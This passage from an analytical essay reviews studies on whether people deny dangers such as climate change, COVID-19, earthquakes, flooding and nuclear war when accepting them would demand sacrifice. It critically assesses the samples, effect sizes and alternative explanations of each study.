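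*Conservative opposition to climate policy may be partially threat based* reports a similar pattern from three studies, the largest with 5,110 participants. Conservatives saw more danger in climate policy than other people did, and less in climate change itself. But none of this shows which belief came first. Someone already convinced that the climate isn't changing would naturally see a carbon tax as a pointless threat to their living standards.

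An Australian study, *A cross-sectional and experimental test of a climate policy systems threat account*, tested whether mitigation threat causes climate change denial. A survey of 451 people again linked right-wing ideology to denial through mitigation threat. In an experiment with 778 people, participants read arguments that climate policy threatened the economic or the cultural order, while a control group read no message. The arguments did not increase denial or reduce support for climate policy, even among people with strongly right-wing views.

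An effect close to the size Campbell and Kay reported would have been hard to miss in a sample this large. But the two experiments are not exact opposites. Right-wing Australians had probably heard many times that climate policy would ruin the economy, so hearing it again may not have made them feel more threatened. Campbell and Kay, by contrast, gave some Republicans a remedy they may not have associated with climate change before. Removing a familiar objection may be easier than strengthening it, in which case solution aversion could be real but hard to produce in a laboratory.

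### Hopeless and hopeful warnings

Other researchers varied how they described the problem and its remedy while keeping both much the same. Feinberg and Willer (2011), in *Apocalypse Soon?*, proposed that dire warnings make some people doubt global warming because the warnings contradict their belief that the world is just, orderly and stable. In two experiments, with 97 and 45 participants, people who strongly believed in a just world became less sceptical of climate change when a dire message included possible solutions, and more sceptical when it offered none. People with a weak belief in a just world did not respond this way.

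In these experiments, offering a solution made people more willing to believe in the problem, whereas in Campbell and Kay's an unwelcome solution made them less willing. The two results are compatible if people's belief in a problem depends on whether they could accept what would follow. But neither message in these experiments told readers what they would have to give up. A hopeful ending makes the future less frightening and makes people more confident that they can do something about the problem, and either effect could explain why they became less sceptical.

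The samples were also far too small. If the 45 people in the second experiment were split into two equal groups, the experiment had only about a one-in-six chance of detecting an effect of 0.29 of a standard deviation, the average that Tannenbaum and colleagues found for fear appeals. In *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (2021), Willer, Abeles and colleagues, including Feinberg, made the same criticism of the original work and proposed to repeat it with 6,860 people. Voelkel and colleagues, including Feinberg and Campbell, retested three other highly cited messaging strategies on 3,216 people and found limited evidence that they persuaded anyone.

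### Protecting the American way of life

System justification is the wish to see existing social and economic arrangements as fair and worth keeping. Feygina and colleagues argued in 2010 that it gives people two reasons to deny environmental problems. Admitting that an economic system has caused great damage makes it look less legitimate, and repairing the damage means changing the system. Believing the warning therefore implies a kind of burden, although it falls on society as well as on the believer.

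Feygina and colleagues tested whether people who value the system respond better to environmental action when it is presented as a way to preserve that system. They ran the experiment on 41 students at New York University, and Kim and colleagues later repeated it. All the students first read that a person's income, health care and chances of a happy marriage depend on the country they live in, and then read a bland remark about environmental research. Half also read that being pro-environmental protects the American way of life and that conserving natural resources is patriotic.

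The students rated how much they intended to do for the environment. After a false debriefing, they could sign seven petitions that seemed unrelated to the experiment. Among students who had not read the patriotic message, those who valued the system more tended to plan to do less and to sign fewer petitions. There was no such tendency among those who had read it.

The details are less convincing. On a nine-point scale, the message appeared to raise intentions by 1.4 points among students high in system justification and to lower them by 1 point among students low in it. If the message had no effect, chance would produce a rise that large about 9% of the time and a fall that large about 13% of the time. Feygina and colleagues took the rise as evidence that the message worked on its intended audience and the fall as evidence that it left other people unaffected, even though the evidence for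 the fall was almost as strong as the evidence for the rise.

Kim and colleagues recruited 567 American adults online, 378 of them in the two groups that matched the original 2010 experiment. They calculated that 170 people would be enough for a 90% chance of detecting an effect on intentions as large as the original one. Each extra point of system justification increased the message's effect on intentions by 0.95 points in the original experiment, but by 0.05 points in the repeat, which is indistinguishable from zero.

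The petition results were closer to what Feygina and colleagues had found. Kim and colleagues added a group who read nothing beforehand. The table gives the estimated share of people who agreed to sign at least four of the seven petitions, for those one standard deviation below and above the average in system justification.

| What people read | Low system justification | High system justification |
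|---|---|---|
| Passage on depending on one's country, without the patriotic message | 61% | 35% |
| The same passage, with the patriotic message | 48% | 50% |
| Nothing | 61% | 40% |

The message appears to have won over some defenders of the system while putting off a similar number of its critics. People signed just over three petitions on average with or without the message, so using it on everyone would not have increased signatures overall. The result also depended on how signing was measured. When Kim and colleagues counted petitions instead of sorting people into those who signed none, a few or most, the message made a detectable difference only for people who scored above about 7.5 out of 9 on system justification, and very few people score that high.

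Another doubt comes from the people who read nothing beforehand. They were the only group in which valuing the system went with intending to do less for the environment, as expected. Feygina and colleagues had expected the passage about depending on one's country to make people more defensive, but it seems to have removed that link even without the patriotic message. Among critics of the system, the passage and the message together lowered intentions to help the environment from 4.97 to 4.30.

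The repeat had its own weaknesses. Participants knew that the petitions were part of the study, but the students in 2010 did not. The average score for system justification was 3.77, well below the middle of the scale, so even the people classed as high scorers only mildly agreed that the system was fair. A sample with more committed defenders of the system might respond differently. However, *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide*, which covers 51,224 people in 60 countries, found no sign that any of eleven messages affected the climate beliefs of conservatives and liberals differently.

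Even a perfect replication would have provided little evidence about denial, because intentions and petition signing measure willingness to act. Someone who already accepts the science may sign a petition because it now sounds patriotic. Feygina and colleagues linked system justification to denial of environmental problems, but only in correlational studies.

### Keeping $20 that would have gone to the climate

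People who act generously when the consequences of a choice are clear often act selfishly once they have an excuse. Dana, Weber and Kuang called this leeway "moral wiggle room" in a 2007 paper on fairness experiments. A man who wants a steak may prefer not to find out how cattle affect the climate, or may decide that scientists are still arguing about it. He can then enjoy the steak and still think of himself as a decent person.

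Stoetzer and Zimmermann (2024), in *A representative survey experiment of motivated climate change denial*, tested whether motivated reasoning leads people to deny climate change. They had good reason to expect an effect, because earlier experiments had found that people who behave selfishly distort their beliefs about other people's behaviour and about marginalised groups. For this registered report, they surveyed 4,000 American adults in May and June 2023.

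In the main comparison, about 800 people could either let $20 go to a charity that fights climate change or keep the money. Another 800 could only divide $20 between two such charities, so they needed no excuse. Everyone was then unexpectedly asked to estimate how many out of 100 climate scientists doubt that human activity is the main cause of recent global warming. Participants could earn up to $4 for accuracy, measured against a real survey of scientists. If people wanted an excuse for keeping the money, those who had the chance to keep it should have given higher estimates.

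To study what information people look for, the researchers gave another two groups of 800 the same choices about the $20, but replaced the question with a choice between two videos. One followed the science and the other visibly played down climate change. A fifth group learned about the videos before deciding about the money, to test whether people take more when they know they will have an excuse.

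| What the researchers compared | With the motive or the excuse | Without it | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists out of 100 thought to doubt human-caused warming | 33.3 | 35.6 | −2.2 (−5.3 to 0.8) |
| People who chose the slanted video | 49.7% | 51.5% | −1.7 points (−6.7 to 3.2) |
| People who kept the $20 | 44.0% | 41.1% | 2.9 points (−2.0 to 7.8) |

None of the three predictions held. People who could keep the money thought that slightly fewer scientists had doubts, the opposite of what Stoetzer and Zimmermann expected, though the difference could easily be due to chance. They were also no keener on the slanted video than people who could not keep the money. Knowing about the videos in advance did not clearly make people greedier, although the data are consistent with an increase of several points. Poorer people, for whom $20 is presumably more tempting,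 showed no more sign of self-deception than richer people.

The experiment could have missed a small effect. The confidence interval rules out an average increase of more than about 0.8 scientists in 100, and about 41% of people kept the money. If the people who let the charity have the money were unaffected, those who kept it raised their answers by at most about 2 points on average. An effect of that size would matter little, since Republicans gave answers about 13 points higher than Democrats in the control group.

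However, the people who gave up the money may also have changed their beliefs. Someone who has just given up $20 for the climate has a motive to believe that the climate needs it. If those who kept the money raised their answers by 5 and the others lowered theirs by 7, the average would fall by about 2, as it did. Stoetzer and Zimmermann found some support for this in an unplanned analysis. Among people who thought that relatively few scientists had doubts, answers were lower when there had been a chance to keep the money. They suggest that temptation may have made beliefs more divided without changing the average, but an unplanned analysis cannot establish this.

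The researchers also checked whether participants had noticed that one video was slanted, since otherwise they could not have used it as an excuse. In the control group, 60% of Republicans chose that video, compared with 39% of Democrats, so participants evidently noticed the slant in its description. People who kept the money were also more likely to choose the slanted video. Self-deception would produce this pattern, but so would existing doubts about climate change, which would give people less reason to donate to a climate charity and more interest in a video that agreed with them.

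One of Stoetzer and Zimmermann's two explanations is that Americans don't consider it shameful to harm the climate, so they need no excuse for doing so. This fits the model of denial described earlier, in which people who feel no guilt can acknowledge a risk and ignore it. Another of their findings weakly supports this explanation. Democrats who could keep the money gave a higher estimate of how many scientists had doubts than Democrats who could not, by about 4.5 in 100, while among Republicans the difference was reversed. Perhaps only Democrats felt guilty enough to want an excuse. But neither difference was statistically significant, and when there are several subgroups to examine, one or two will usually look interesting by chance.

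Their other explanation is that loyalty to a political group matters more than the wish to justify one's own behaviour. In the University of Bonn's *Why Are People Climate Change Deniers?* (2024), Zimmermann says denial seems to be part of some groups' political identity. The university adds that the main result could be good news, since information campaigns are more likely to correct mistakes that people have no wish to keep.

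### Paying less attention to emissions

People might also persuade themselves that what they buy does little harm, since few are sure how much CO2 it emits. In *Uncertainty about Carbon Impact and the Willingness to Avoid CO2 Emissions*, Pace, Imai and colleagues (2023) asked 1,128 Americans to guess the emissions from things such as a steak, a flight and a month of gas heating. Only about 6% were highly confident in their guesses.

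The researchers then ran two experiments with 2,219 people in total, but only one, with 714 participants, tested for self-serving beliefs. Participants in that experiment could buy an imaginary product for less than the £2 it was worth to them and keep the difference. Buying it released real carbon dioxide, and to find out how much, they had to study a vague signal on the screen. One group did this before learning what the numbers were for, while the other already knew that a high number would mean a dirtier product and a less comfortable decision. Babcock's bargaining experiment had revealed a bias by varying the timing of information in the same way.

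This experiment found no evidence of self-deception. The correct answer was 60. People who did not yet know what the numbers meant gave an average answer of 62.7. Those who did know answered about 2 points higher, whereas self-deception would have lowered their answers. The confidence interval rules out a self-serving error of more than about 4 points. People with a motive to ignore the signal did not spend less time on it either. The signal was easy to misread, since only about half of the first group got the answer exactly right.

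Pace and colleagues also varied the price between 25p and £1.75, which let them test whether people distort their beliefs more when honesty costs them more. A person who refused to buy gave up £1.75 when the price was 25p, but only 25p when the price was £1.75. If cost matters in this way, people should have underestimated emissions most at the lowest price. The estimates leaned in that direction, since knowing what the numbers meant lowered answers by about 3 points at 25p and raised them by about 6 at £1.75. But a difference of this size would arise by chance roughly a quarter of the time, so Pace and colleagues rightly don't treat it as evidence.

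Their other experiment suggests why people may not have bothered to deceive themselves. Participants would give up about £2.70 to prevent 4 kilograms of emissions, but only about £4 to prevent 20 kilograms. If five times the emissions trouble people only slightly more, they gain little peace of mind by believing that a product is cleaner than it is. Convincing themselves that emissions do no harm might be more comforting, but the experiment did not test that.

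### A small excuse and a large sacrifice

People do reason about climate change with some bias. *The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2020) found that people trusted messages on climate change more when the messages suited their politics, in an experiment that ruled out prior beliefs as an explanation. It found the same for immigration, crime and gun laws. The findings on motivated reasoning therefore differ mostly by motive, since political motives often affect beliefs but a small personal gain did not in two careful experiments.

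The experiments that found no effect deserve more weight than their number suggests. Small experiments with dull results often go unpublished, which makes the published evidence for an effect look stronger than it is. The journal that published Stoetzer and Zimmermann's study had agreed to do so whatever the results. The conditions also favoured self-deception in one respect. Bénabou and Tirole expect people to distort beliefs most readily when a mistake does them little harm. Misjudging how many scientists have doubts does nobody any harm, and the payment for accuracy was at most a slight deterrent.

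Still, keeping $20 is very different from facing the loss of a livelihood. The researchers selected only one participant in ten for an extra payment and carried out only one of that person's two decisions, so in the main comparison the money a person kept was worth $1 on average. Keeping so little can't have caused much guilt, and escaping that guilt would rarely be worth the effort of denial, even for someone who would deny almost anything to save his job.

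The timing also differed, because participants decided about the money before they heard the question about scientists. Believing in climate change therefore committed them to nothing further, and at most made them feel worse about what they had already done. Owen, the baker, has not yet made any of his sacrifice and can still avoid it by disbelieving the clinic. People may defend themselves against a future demand in ways they would not against a past one.

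Someone who did want to excuse keeping the $20 also had better excuses than denying the science. Zimmermann mentions the frequent flyer who says that the plane would have taken off anyway or that one flight makes no difference. Saying that $20 makes no difference is even easier, and nearly true. Stoetzer and Zimmermann's question would not have detected such an excuse. A person asked to give up a career could not dismiss the sacrifice as trivial, so doubting the danger might become more attractive, but they could still say that one career makes no difference to the climate.

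These experiments therefore make it less likely that people distort their beliefs about climate change whenever honesty would require a sacrifice, but they do not test large sacrifices. The experiments on remedies do involve policies that would transform an economy, but the Republicans who rejected regulation may have been concerned about the size of government rather than their own bills.

Researchers could separate the effect of personal cost from that of opposition to the policy by describing the same carbon tax to everyone and varying only who loses money. They would tell a random half of the participants that a rebate would leave their household $1,000 a year better off, and tell the rest that they would be $1,000 a year worse off. They would then ask everyone how much they expect the planet to warm. Dislike of taxes and distrust of the people proposing them should affect both groups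 equally, so a lower forecast from the group told it would lose money would be much better evidence that personal cost influences belief than anything in Campbell and Kay's data. The loss would still be hypothetical, which is one reason to look at recessions, when people really do become poorer.

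## Field evidence from COVID-19, hazard zones and recessions

### Workers with a return date

In May 2020, American employers were starting to call back staff whom they had furloughed or sent home to work. Orhun, Cohn and Raymond (2024), in *Motivated Optimism and Workplace Risk*, surveyed workers who had no choice about returning. The researchers asked them how much going back would add to their risk of catching COVID-19 and how badly an infection would affect their health. Workers due back soon were more optimistic on both questions than workers due back later, but more pessimistic about the risk of catching the virus at home.

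Workers didn't choose their return dates, so they couldn't have picked one to suit their opinion of the virus. If the dates were also unrelated to how safe each workplace was, both groups should have given much the same answers. Some dates may have depended on safety, though, because employers in towns with few cases could probably reopen sooner, and their staff would have been right to worry less about the office. But staying home is also safer in a town with few cases, and the workers due back soon thought it was more dangerous than the other group did. Employers may also have sent reassuring memos about hand sanitiser the week before reopening. This is harder to rule out, although such memos shouldn't have made anyone more worried about staying home.

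The difference was larger among workers who were 60 or over or had medical conditions that made COVID-19 more dangerous. Orhun explains that these workers were the most anxious about going back, so they had the most to gain from "deadening their worries" (University of Michigan School of Information, *Workers returning to the office become more optimistic about COVID-19 safety*, 2022). The researchers surveyed more than 3,800 people and found no sign that the effect depended on politics, income, education, gender or attitude to risk.

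This is good evidence that dread changes people's beliefs about a real and serious hazard, but not that their beliefs change because of what they would have to give up by acting on them. The workers had to go back whatever they believed, so deciding that the office was dangerous would not have required them to give anything up. They also differ from the workers in Akerlof and Dickens's model, who choose a dangerous job for the pay and then talk themselves into feeling safe. A person with no decision to make loses little by being optimistic, unless optimism makes them careless about masks. Someone who could refuse to go back would have more reason to judge the risk accurately, but if refusing meant losing her wages, she would also have a new reason to play it down.

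If people start to play down a danger only when they are about to face it, a study that surveys them a year earlier could find no bias.

### Lunch during a pandemic

An experiment in Lund, Sweden, came much closer to testing the effect of cost. *Motivated Risk Assessments* (Islam, 2021) randomly varied how much students would lose if they decided that cafés were too dangerous to visit. In March and April 2021, when Sweden had kept its cafés open and infections in the region were rising, Islam asked students aged 18 to 30 how dangerous it was to visit a café, and how worried they would be about their own health and about infecting other people. He then gave each student a voucher for a local café. Half received about $2, enough for a coffee, and the rest about $12, enough for a decent lunch. Fifteen days later, when the vouchers had expired, 434 students answered the same questions again.

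Of the 218 students with the larger voucher, 107 used it, compared with 19 of the 216 with the smaller one. Over the two weeks, students with the smaller voucher came to see cafés as more dangerous, as one might expect when infections are rising, while those with the larger voucher came to see them as less dangerous. Islam had recorded this prediction before collecting the data. The table shows how much the larger voucher changed the students' answers between the two surveys.

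| Question | Effect of the larger voucher (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Overall danger of visiting a café | −0.24 standard deviations (−0.38 to −0.10) |
| Worry about infecting others | −0.28 standard deviations (−0.43 to −0.13) |
| Worry about one's own health | −0.10 standard deviations (−0.23 to 0.03) |
| Share of new infections due to cafés and restaurants | −3.3 percentage points (−5.9 to −0.6) |

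The last question is the only one about a checkable fact, and its result is the least reliable. The students initially attributed about a fifth of new infections to cafés and restaurants. More than half of the 3.3-point effect arises because the students who later got the larger voucher happened to start with higher estimates. In the final survey alone, the two groups differed by only 1.5 points, which could easily be chance. Islam paid for accuracy on this question, partly to stop students from saying what they thought he wanted to hear. But he paid only one student per survey, up to $65, so a perfect answer was worth about 15 cents on average. The result for overall danger is more reliable because the two groups' initial answers were almost the same.

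Islam tested whether students worried less because they had been to a café and come to no harm. He had everyone who used a voucher answer the questions about danger and worry again just before going in. Their ratings of the overall danger had already fallen by a third of a standard deviation, and they fell no further after the visit. He concludes that students played down the risk to justify going. However, this survey reached only the students who had decided to go. If some students had become less worried for another reason, they would have been the ones who turned up. Students with the larger voucher did not report reading more news about the virus or looking up the risks, which makes ordinary learning a less likely explanation but doesn't rule out a change of mood.

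Two results fit the idea that people distort a belief only if it would otherwise make them feel guilty. The voucher mostly affected worry about infecting other people. It also had a large effect on altruistic students and little or none on less altruistic ones, who presumably could have eaten their lunch without guilt whatever the risk. Islam instead explains these results by arguing that the danger to others is harder to judge, which makes it easier to believe what is convenient, and that sociable people suffer most from staying away from cafés.

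Students with the larger voucher also tended to remember their original ratings as lower than they had been. If a researcher had asked them only at the end, they might have sincerely said that they had never thought cafés were very dangerous. Some students had read at the start about the long-term effects of COVID-19 and the danger that young people posed to older ones. This made them rate cafés as more dangerous, but the voucher seemed to affect them just as much.

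Stoetzer and Zimmermann found no such bias among Americans who could keep $20 meant for a climate charity, perhaps because those participants had already made their choice when they were asked, while the students in Lund still had theirs to justify. Even so, the Lund study covered only one café and a few hundred healthy young people, none of whom stood to lose more than a lunch.

### Lost income and political party

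Collins, Mandel and Schywiola (2021), in *Political Identity Over Personal Impact*, analysed a Pew Research Center survey of 6,383 Republicans and Democrats, conducted from 19 to 24 March 2020. About 30% lived in a household where someone had lost a job or taken a pay cut because of the outbreak. The researchers measured perceived threat by combining three questions, about the threat to public health, the respondent's own health and the American economy.

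Households that had lost income saw slightly more of a threat than others did, although they should have seen less if financial sacrifice makes people doubt a danger. On a standardised scale, losing income was associated with an increase in perceived threat of 0.03 among Democrats, which is indistinguishable from zero, and about 0.15 among Republicans. Republicans who had lost income were also slightly more likely to consider the restrictions necessary, even though closed shops and restaurants must have been one reason for the losses.

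These results are weak evidence against the claim. By late March people had already lost the money, and doubting the virus would not have brought it back. Jobs may also have disappeared fastest where the outbreak was worst, so the people who lost them could have had better evidence of the danger. Someone who has just been laid off also has good reason to call the virus a threat to the economy. Restaurant owners waiting to hear whether they must close would be a better test, because their income still depends on how seriously everyone takes the disease.

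Party accounted for about 8% of the variation in perceived threat, and income loss for almost none. Among people whose households had lost no income, Republicans scored 0.51 lower than Democrats on that measure. *Partisanship, health behavior, and policy attitudes*, which reports a survey from the same week, found that demographic and geographic differences could not explain the gap between the parties in behaviour and policy views, so Republicans were not less cautious simply because they lived in places with less disease. Group loyalty is one possible reason, and Republican politicians were playing down the threat at the time. To test whether shopkeepers doubted the virus because of their shops, researchers would first have to compare shopkeepers and office workers who vote the same way.

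In Collins and colleagues' data, the partisan gap in perceived threat was a little under a quarter smaller among people who had lost income. In *Personal hardship narrows the partisan gap in COVID-19 and climate change responses*, Constantino, Cooperman and colleagues found a similar pattern in three national surveys in 2020. Republicans and Democrats who had bad experiences with COVID-19 differed less in their concern, policy support and behaviour.

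Hardship in that study is a broad category that, according to Nautilus' *Is COVID-19 becoming less polarizing?*, can include effects on a person's job, their own health, and the health of friends and family. These experiences may teach people different things. A man who watched his brother struggle to breathe has learned about the disease, while a man whose bar closed has learned what fighting it can cost. If that cost motivates people to doubt the danger, the bar owner should be more tempted to doubt it, but a single measure of hardship would combine the two men's answers. The study also compared different people at the same time rather than tracking how each person's views changed, so people who were already worried may simply have noticed or reported more hardship.

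In *Recent personal and vicarious experience with COVID-19*, Delporte, De Witte and colleagues (2025) followed people in Belgium over time, surveying about 5,000 in each of five waves between December 2020 and May 2021. They asked separately about infection and recovery. After catching the virus, or seeing someone they cared about catch it, people became less optimistic about avoiding infection but more optimistic about recovering well. Both changes look like ordinary learning. An illness in the family makes infection seem more likely, and most people who were well enough to fill in a survey had probably recovered without much trouble. A wish for comfort should have made them more optimistic about both. Asking only how "concerned" people were would not have shown that the two beliefs had moved in opposite directions.

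### Dormitories in an earthquake zone

In the 1980s, seismologists warned of a 90% chance that a major earthquake would hit the Los Angeles Basin within twenty years. The psychologist Darrin Lehman read their report when he moved to the University of California, Los Angeles, and discovered that his new office tower had one of the worst safety ratings on campus. He and his colleague Shelley Taylor asked people there what they thought about the risk. As the Los Angeles Times' *How Are We Going to Cope With the Big One?* (1986) recounts, one psychologist was unconcerned because he worked on the top floor and would end up on top if the building collapsed. Another man was unconcerned because he worked in the basement, the safest floor.

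Lehman and Taylor then surveyed 120 students for a study published in 1987, half in high-rise dormitories rated "very poor" and half in three-storey wooden buildings rated "good". Most students in both kinds of building were only "a little" worried. On average, the students put the chance of a major earthquake at 63%, and 82% gave a figure below the experts' 90%. Lehman and Taylor concluded that people at risk cope by ignoring the danger or denying how serious it is, and do so more when the danger is greater.

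The average of 63% is weaker evidence of denial than it looks. Most of the students had heard of the report, but only 5% had read it, so many of them may not have known the experts' figure. That figure was also a forecast, not a known probability like the odds on a coin. No magnitude 7 earthquake struck the basin in the next twenty years, which doesn't refute a 90% forecast but does make 63% look more reasonable. A badly built dormitory makes an earthquake more lethal but no more likely, so the useful comparison is between students in the two kinds of building. Those in the dangerous buildings were no more than "a little" worried, which is suspicious, but with 60 students in each group, only fairly large differences would have shown up reliably.

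Even if the students in the towers were in denial, the burden of acting probably doesn't explain it. A student might doubt the seismologists to avoid moving out in the middle of a degree, but that wouldn't explain why none of the students had collected a torch, a radio and a container of water, which cost very little. Lehman suggested that people see earthquakes as beyond their control and so manage their feelings instead. Another possible explanation comes from a later article in the Los Angeles Times (1994), which mentioned some evidence that young men, and college students in particular, don't prepare at all.

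Delporte and colleagues describe a study by Burger and Palmer in which people questioned straight after an earthquake did not think they were less likely than others to be injured in a natural disaster. Three months later, they again thought they were less likely. The price of bottled water and the difficulty of moving house had presumably not changed, so something else must have restored their confidence, perhaps because their fear had faded.

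Economic interest did lead some people to deny an earthquake in public. According to a book discussed in the same Los Angeles Times article, San Francisco's civic leaders confirmed 500 deaths from the 1906 disaster, though the true number was probably closer to 3,000. They also preferred to blame the fires, because people fear earthquakes more and that fear might have hurt business. Leaders who chose the less frightening figure presumably had some idea of the other one, so this looks more like strategy than sincere disbelief.

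### Houses by the sea

Coastal homeowners have more at stake than students, because their house is often most of what they own. For *Going Underwater?*, Bakkensen and Barrage (2022) surveyed people door to door in Rhode Island and found that they significantly underestimated the risk of flooding. People by the coast tended to worry less than people inland, according to Pacific Standard's *If Americans Keep Ignoring Flood Risk, We Could Face a Housing-Market Crash*. In the flood zone, 40% were "not at all" worried about flooding in the next ten years.

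Pacific Standard contrasts this calm with a one-in-seven yearly chance of flooding for the average property in the sample, which would mean about a 79% chance of at least one flood in ten years. But the one-in-seven figure applies after the sea has risen another foot, which will probably take longer than the ten years people were thinking about, so some people who weren't worried may have been less wrong than the comparison suggests.

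The harder problem is that people choose where to live. Suppose floods will cost the owner of a seafront house an average of $4,000 a year, and everybody thinks a sea view is worth $5,000 a year. Half of the house-hunters expect floods to cost $2,000 a year, so they buy by the sea. The other half expect $6,000, so they buy inland. Anyone who surveyed the owners a year later would find that those on the coast underestimated the risk and those inland overestimated it, although nobody had changed their mind. Bakkensen and Barrage found that people had sorted themselves both by how much risk they saw and by how much they valued living near the water.

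The same thing could happen in any dangerous trade. If most bakers who worry about flour dust leave early, those still working after twenty years will be unusually relaxed about it, and an interviewer could easily mistake this for denial.

Pacific Standard offers a second possibility, that an ocean view tempts people into a reckless purchase and they revise their beliefs afterwards. Cognitive dissonance would predict this, and so would implied cost, since an owner who accepted the risk might feel obliged to sell or to pay for flood protection. Sorting and revision could both occur. To measure how much each contributes, researchers would have to survey the same buyers before they start looking and again after they move in.

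Home prices at least suggest that the optimism is sincere. Bakkensen and Barrage estimate that coastal homes in their main study area cost 6% to 13% more than they would if buyers judged the flood risk correctly. People may tell an interviewer that they aren't worried just to sound brave, but they are unlikely to pay thousands of dollars extra for a home for that reason.

*The effect of different extreme weather events on attitudes toward climate change* partly avoids the problem of sorting. It used data from 2010 to 2014 to compare changes in attitudes between people who had been struck by a disaster and people who had not. Because the method looks at changes, it doesn't matter if the two groups started with different beliefs. Floods, hurricanes and severe storms had no significant effect on how serious people thought climate change was. Fires increased support for climate action, but the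 effect was gone a year later. A flooded homeowner has new evidence of danger and also a new reason to fear for the value of the house, and these could cancel out. It is at least as likely that people see one flood as weak evidence about the global climate, which would be quite reasonable.

People who believe in a danger often do little about it. The Columbia Basin Bulletin's *Believing In Climate Change Doesn’t Mean Coastal Homeowners Prepare For Climate Change* describes a pilot study of 662 people in a coastal county of North Carolina. It found that owners had taken few steps to strengthen their homes and weren't considering more. The expense they expected could not fully explain this. So we can't infer from an unprotected house that its owner doubts the risk or was put off by the price of protection.

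### Unemployment and global warming

Few people choose to live through a recession, so self-selection is less of a problem in studies of how recessions affect belief. A recession also makes the sacrifices of climate policy harder to bear without changing the scientific evidence. If people's beliefs depend partly on the sacrifices those beliefs would require, doubt about global warming should rise and fall with unemployment.

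The share of Americans who believed global warming was happening fell after the financial crisis of 2008. The economists Matthew Kahn and Matthew Kotchen found that when unemployment rose in a state, its residents became less likely to think global warming was happening. The political scientists Lyle Scruggs and Salil Benegal also blamed the recession for the national decline and pointed to a similar pattern in Europe. They expected belief to recover along with the job market.

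But Republican politicians were turning against climate legislation at about the time that people were losing their jobs, and voters who follow their party would have become more doubtful even in a boom. A 2017 analysis by Matto Mildenberger and Anthony Leiserowitz dealt with this problem better by following the same people from before the worst of the recession until afterwards. Belief in climate change had declined, but no more among people whose own finances or local economies had suffered than among others. Mildenberger and Leiserowitz thought that signals from political leaders were a more likely cause.

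The study that followed individuals deserves more weight than the other two because its method is better suited to this question. If the prospect of sacrifice caused the doubt, the people for whom sacrifice had become most painful should have shown it most. The study's result still leaves some room for an effect of the recession. Only a minority of people lose a job even in a severe recession, so the comparison can't be very precise. Many people who keep their jobs also fear losing them, and if the whole country feels poorer, comparing people who lost jobs with people who didn't will understate the recession's effect.

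People in a recession may also simply be preoccupied with other problems. Yoon and Yang (2026), in *Social learning drives underprioritization of collective challenges*, looked at the share of Americans who called climate change or the economy a top national priority between 2007 and 2024. In years when one share rose, the other tended to fall, with a correlation of −0.77. This rests on at most 17 yearly changes, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to −0.9. About 75% of respondents chose the economy and 35% chose climate change, so they could name both, and the question's wording didn't force the trade-off. But someone who has just lost a job can stop calling climate change a top priority without doubting the science, so these answers don't show whether people's beliefs about climate change shifted.

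Yoon and Yang propose a mechanism that involves no resistance to sacrifice. In their model, the share of a group that worries about an issue settles at

(1 − s)I + s f(X).

Here, I is how serious the issue is, s is how much people rely on each other's opinions instead of their own experience, X is the share of their peers who worry, and f is a function that exaggerates the majority view among those peers. The value of s is low for the economy, because people notice prices and wages for themselves, and high for climate change, because few people can observe the global climate.

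Suppose the economy and climate change are equally serious, with I = 0.7, and members of two political parties listen only to their own side. Let s be 0.2 for the economy and 0.8 for climate change. In a party where only 22% worry about the climate, f might turn that into 10%, and worry stays at 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.22. In the other party, f might turn 92% into 98%, which keeps worry at about 92%. Across the whole country, an average of 57% worry about the climate, so most people are worried about it, as most Americans are. But worry about the economy is higher, settling at about 72% in both parties. If a slump makes the economy more serious, the gap widens even though nobody has become less worried about the climate.

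The model shows that such a pattern could arise without motivated reasoning, but not that it did. It also can't account for Kahn and Kotchen's report that some people stopped believing the planet is warming.

### Oil workers and a Norwegian village

Workers in coal, oil and gas would lose more from a rapid end to fossil fuels than most people lose in a recession. If they doubt global warming more than their neighbours do, the threat to their jobs is an obvious possible explanation. But people alarmed about the climate would also be less likely to join an oil company and more likely to leave. Those who stay hear their employer's view every day, and they may live in towns where both parties defend the industry. A survey of current workers can't separate these influences. It would help to follow people from before they apply for apprenticeships until some years into the job, especially if researchers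 also tracked rejected applicants, who wanted the same career but ended up with less reason to defend the industry.

The sociologist Kari Norgaard spent the unusually warm winter of 2000 to 2001 in a rural community in Norway, a country that has grown rich on oil and gas. The snow came late, and the ski slopes had to rely on artificial snow. The people she interviewed knew about global warming and accepted the science. They mentioned it when they talked about the weather, then moved on, and it hardly featured in local politics or in their plans. When Norgaard pressed them, they spoke of feeling helpless and guilty, and some remarked that Norway was a small country or that the Americans were worse.

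A pollster would have counted nearly all of these people as believers. They had arranged their lives so that the danger seldom came up, but they had not lowered their estimate of it, as Owen the baker might if he decided that the clinic had exaggerated the risk to his lungs. Guilt appears to have played a part, and they would have had little reason to feel guilty unless they felt to some degree that they ought to act. But Norgaard had no comparison group with less to give up, and people who feel helpless may avoid a painful subject even when nobody is asking them to give up anything.

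## Surveys and interviews on nuclear war

The Norwegian villagers accepted the science of global warming and carried on much as before. Americans during the Cold War may have treated the threat of nuclear war the same way. Most expected a nuclear war to kill them, so indifference to strangers or to future generations can't explain why so few tried to prevent one. Either they doubted that war was likely, or they thought it was likely but had some other reason for doing nothing.

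### What Americans believed during the Cold War

The psychologist Susan Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed more than 50 studies conducted since 1945. People in Pittsburgh put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three on average, and people in Chicago at one in two. About half of Americans told Gallup that a war was unlikely in the next ten years. Few expected to survive one, and the share who rated their own chances of survival as poor rose from about 40% in the 1950s to about 70% in the early 1980s. Fiske calculated that Americans were in effect giving themselves about a one in three chance of dying in a nuclear attack.

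When asked, respondents said the prospect of nuclear war frightened them, but they seldom thought about it otherwise. About 77% supported a mutual freeze on nuclear weapons, which required nothing of them personally. Hardly anyone wrote to a politician, signed a petition or gave money to a campaign, and Fiske concluded that "most people do nothing."

People grew more pessimistic about surviving a nuclear war, which is hard to reconcile with denial. In the early 1950s, 68% thought the armed forces would at least prevent heavy damage. By the 1980s, when both sides had hydrogen bombs and long-range missiles, people no longer believed this. Anyone trying to avoid a frightening truth had good reason to keep believing it. But fatalism can also be convenient, because someone who expects to die in any nuclear war has no reason to dig a shelter.

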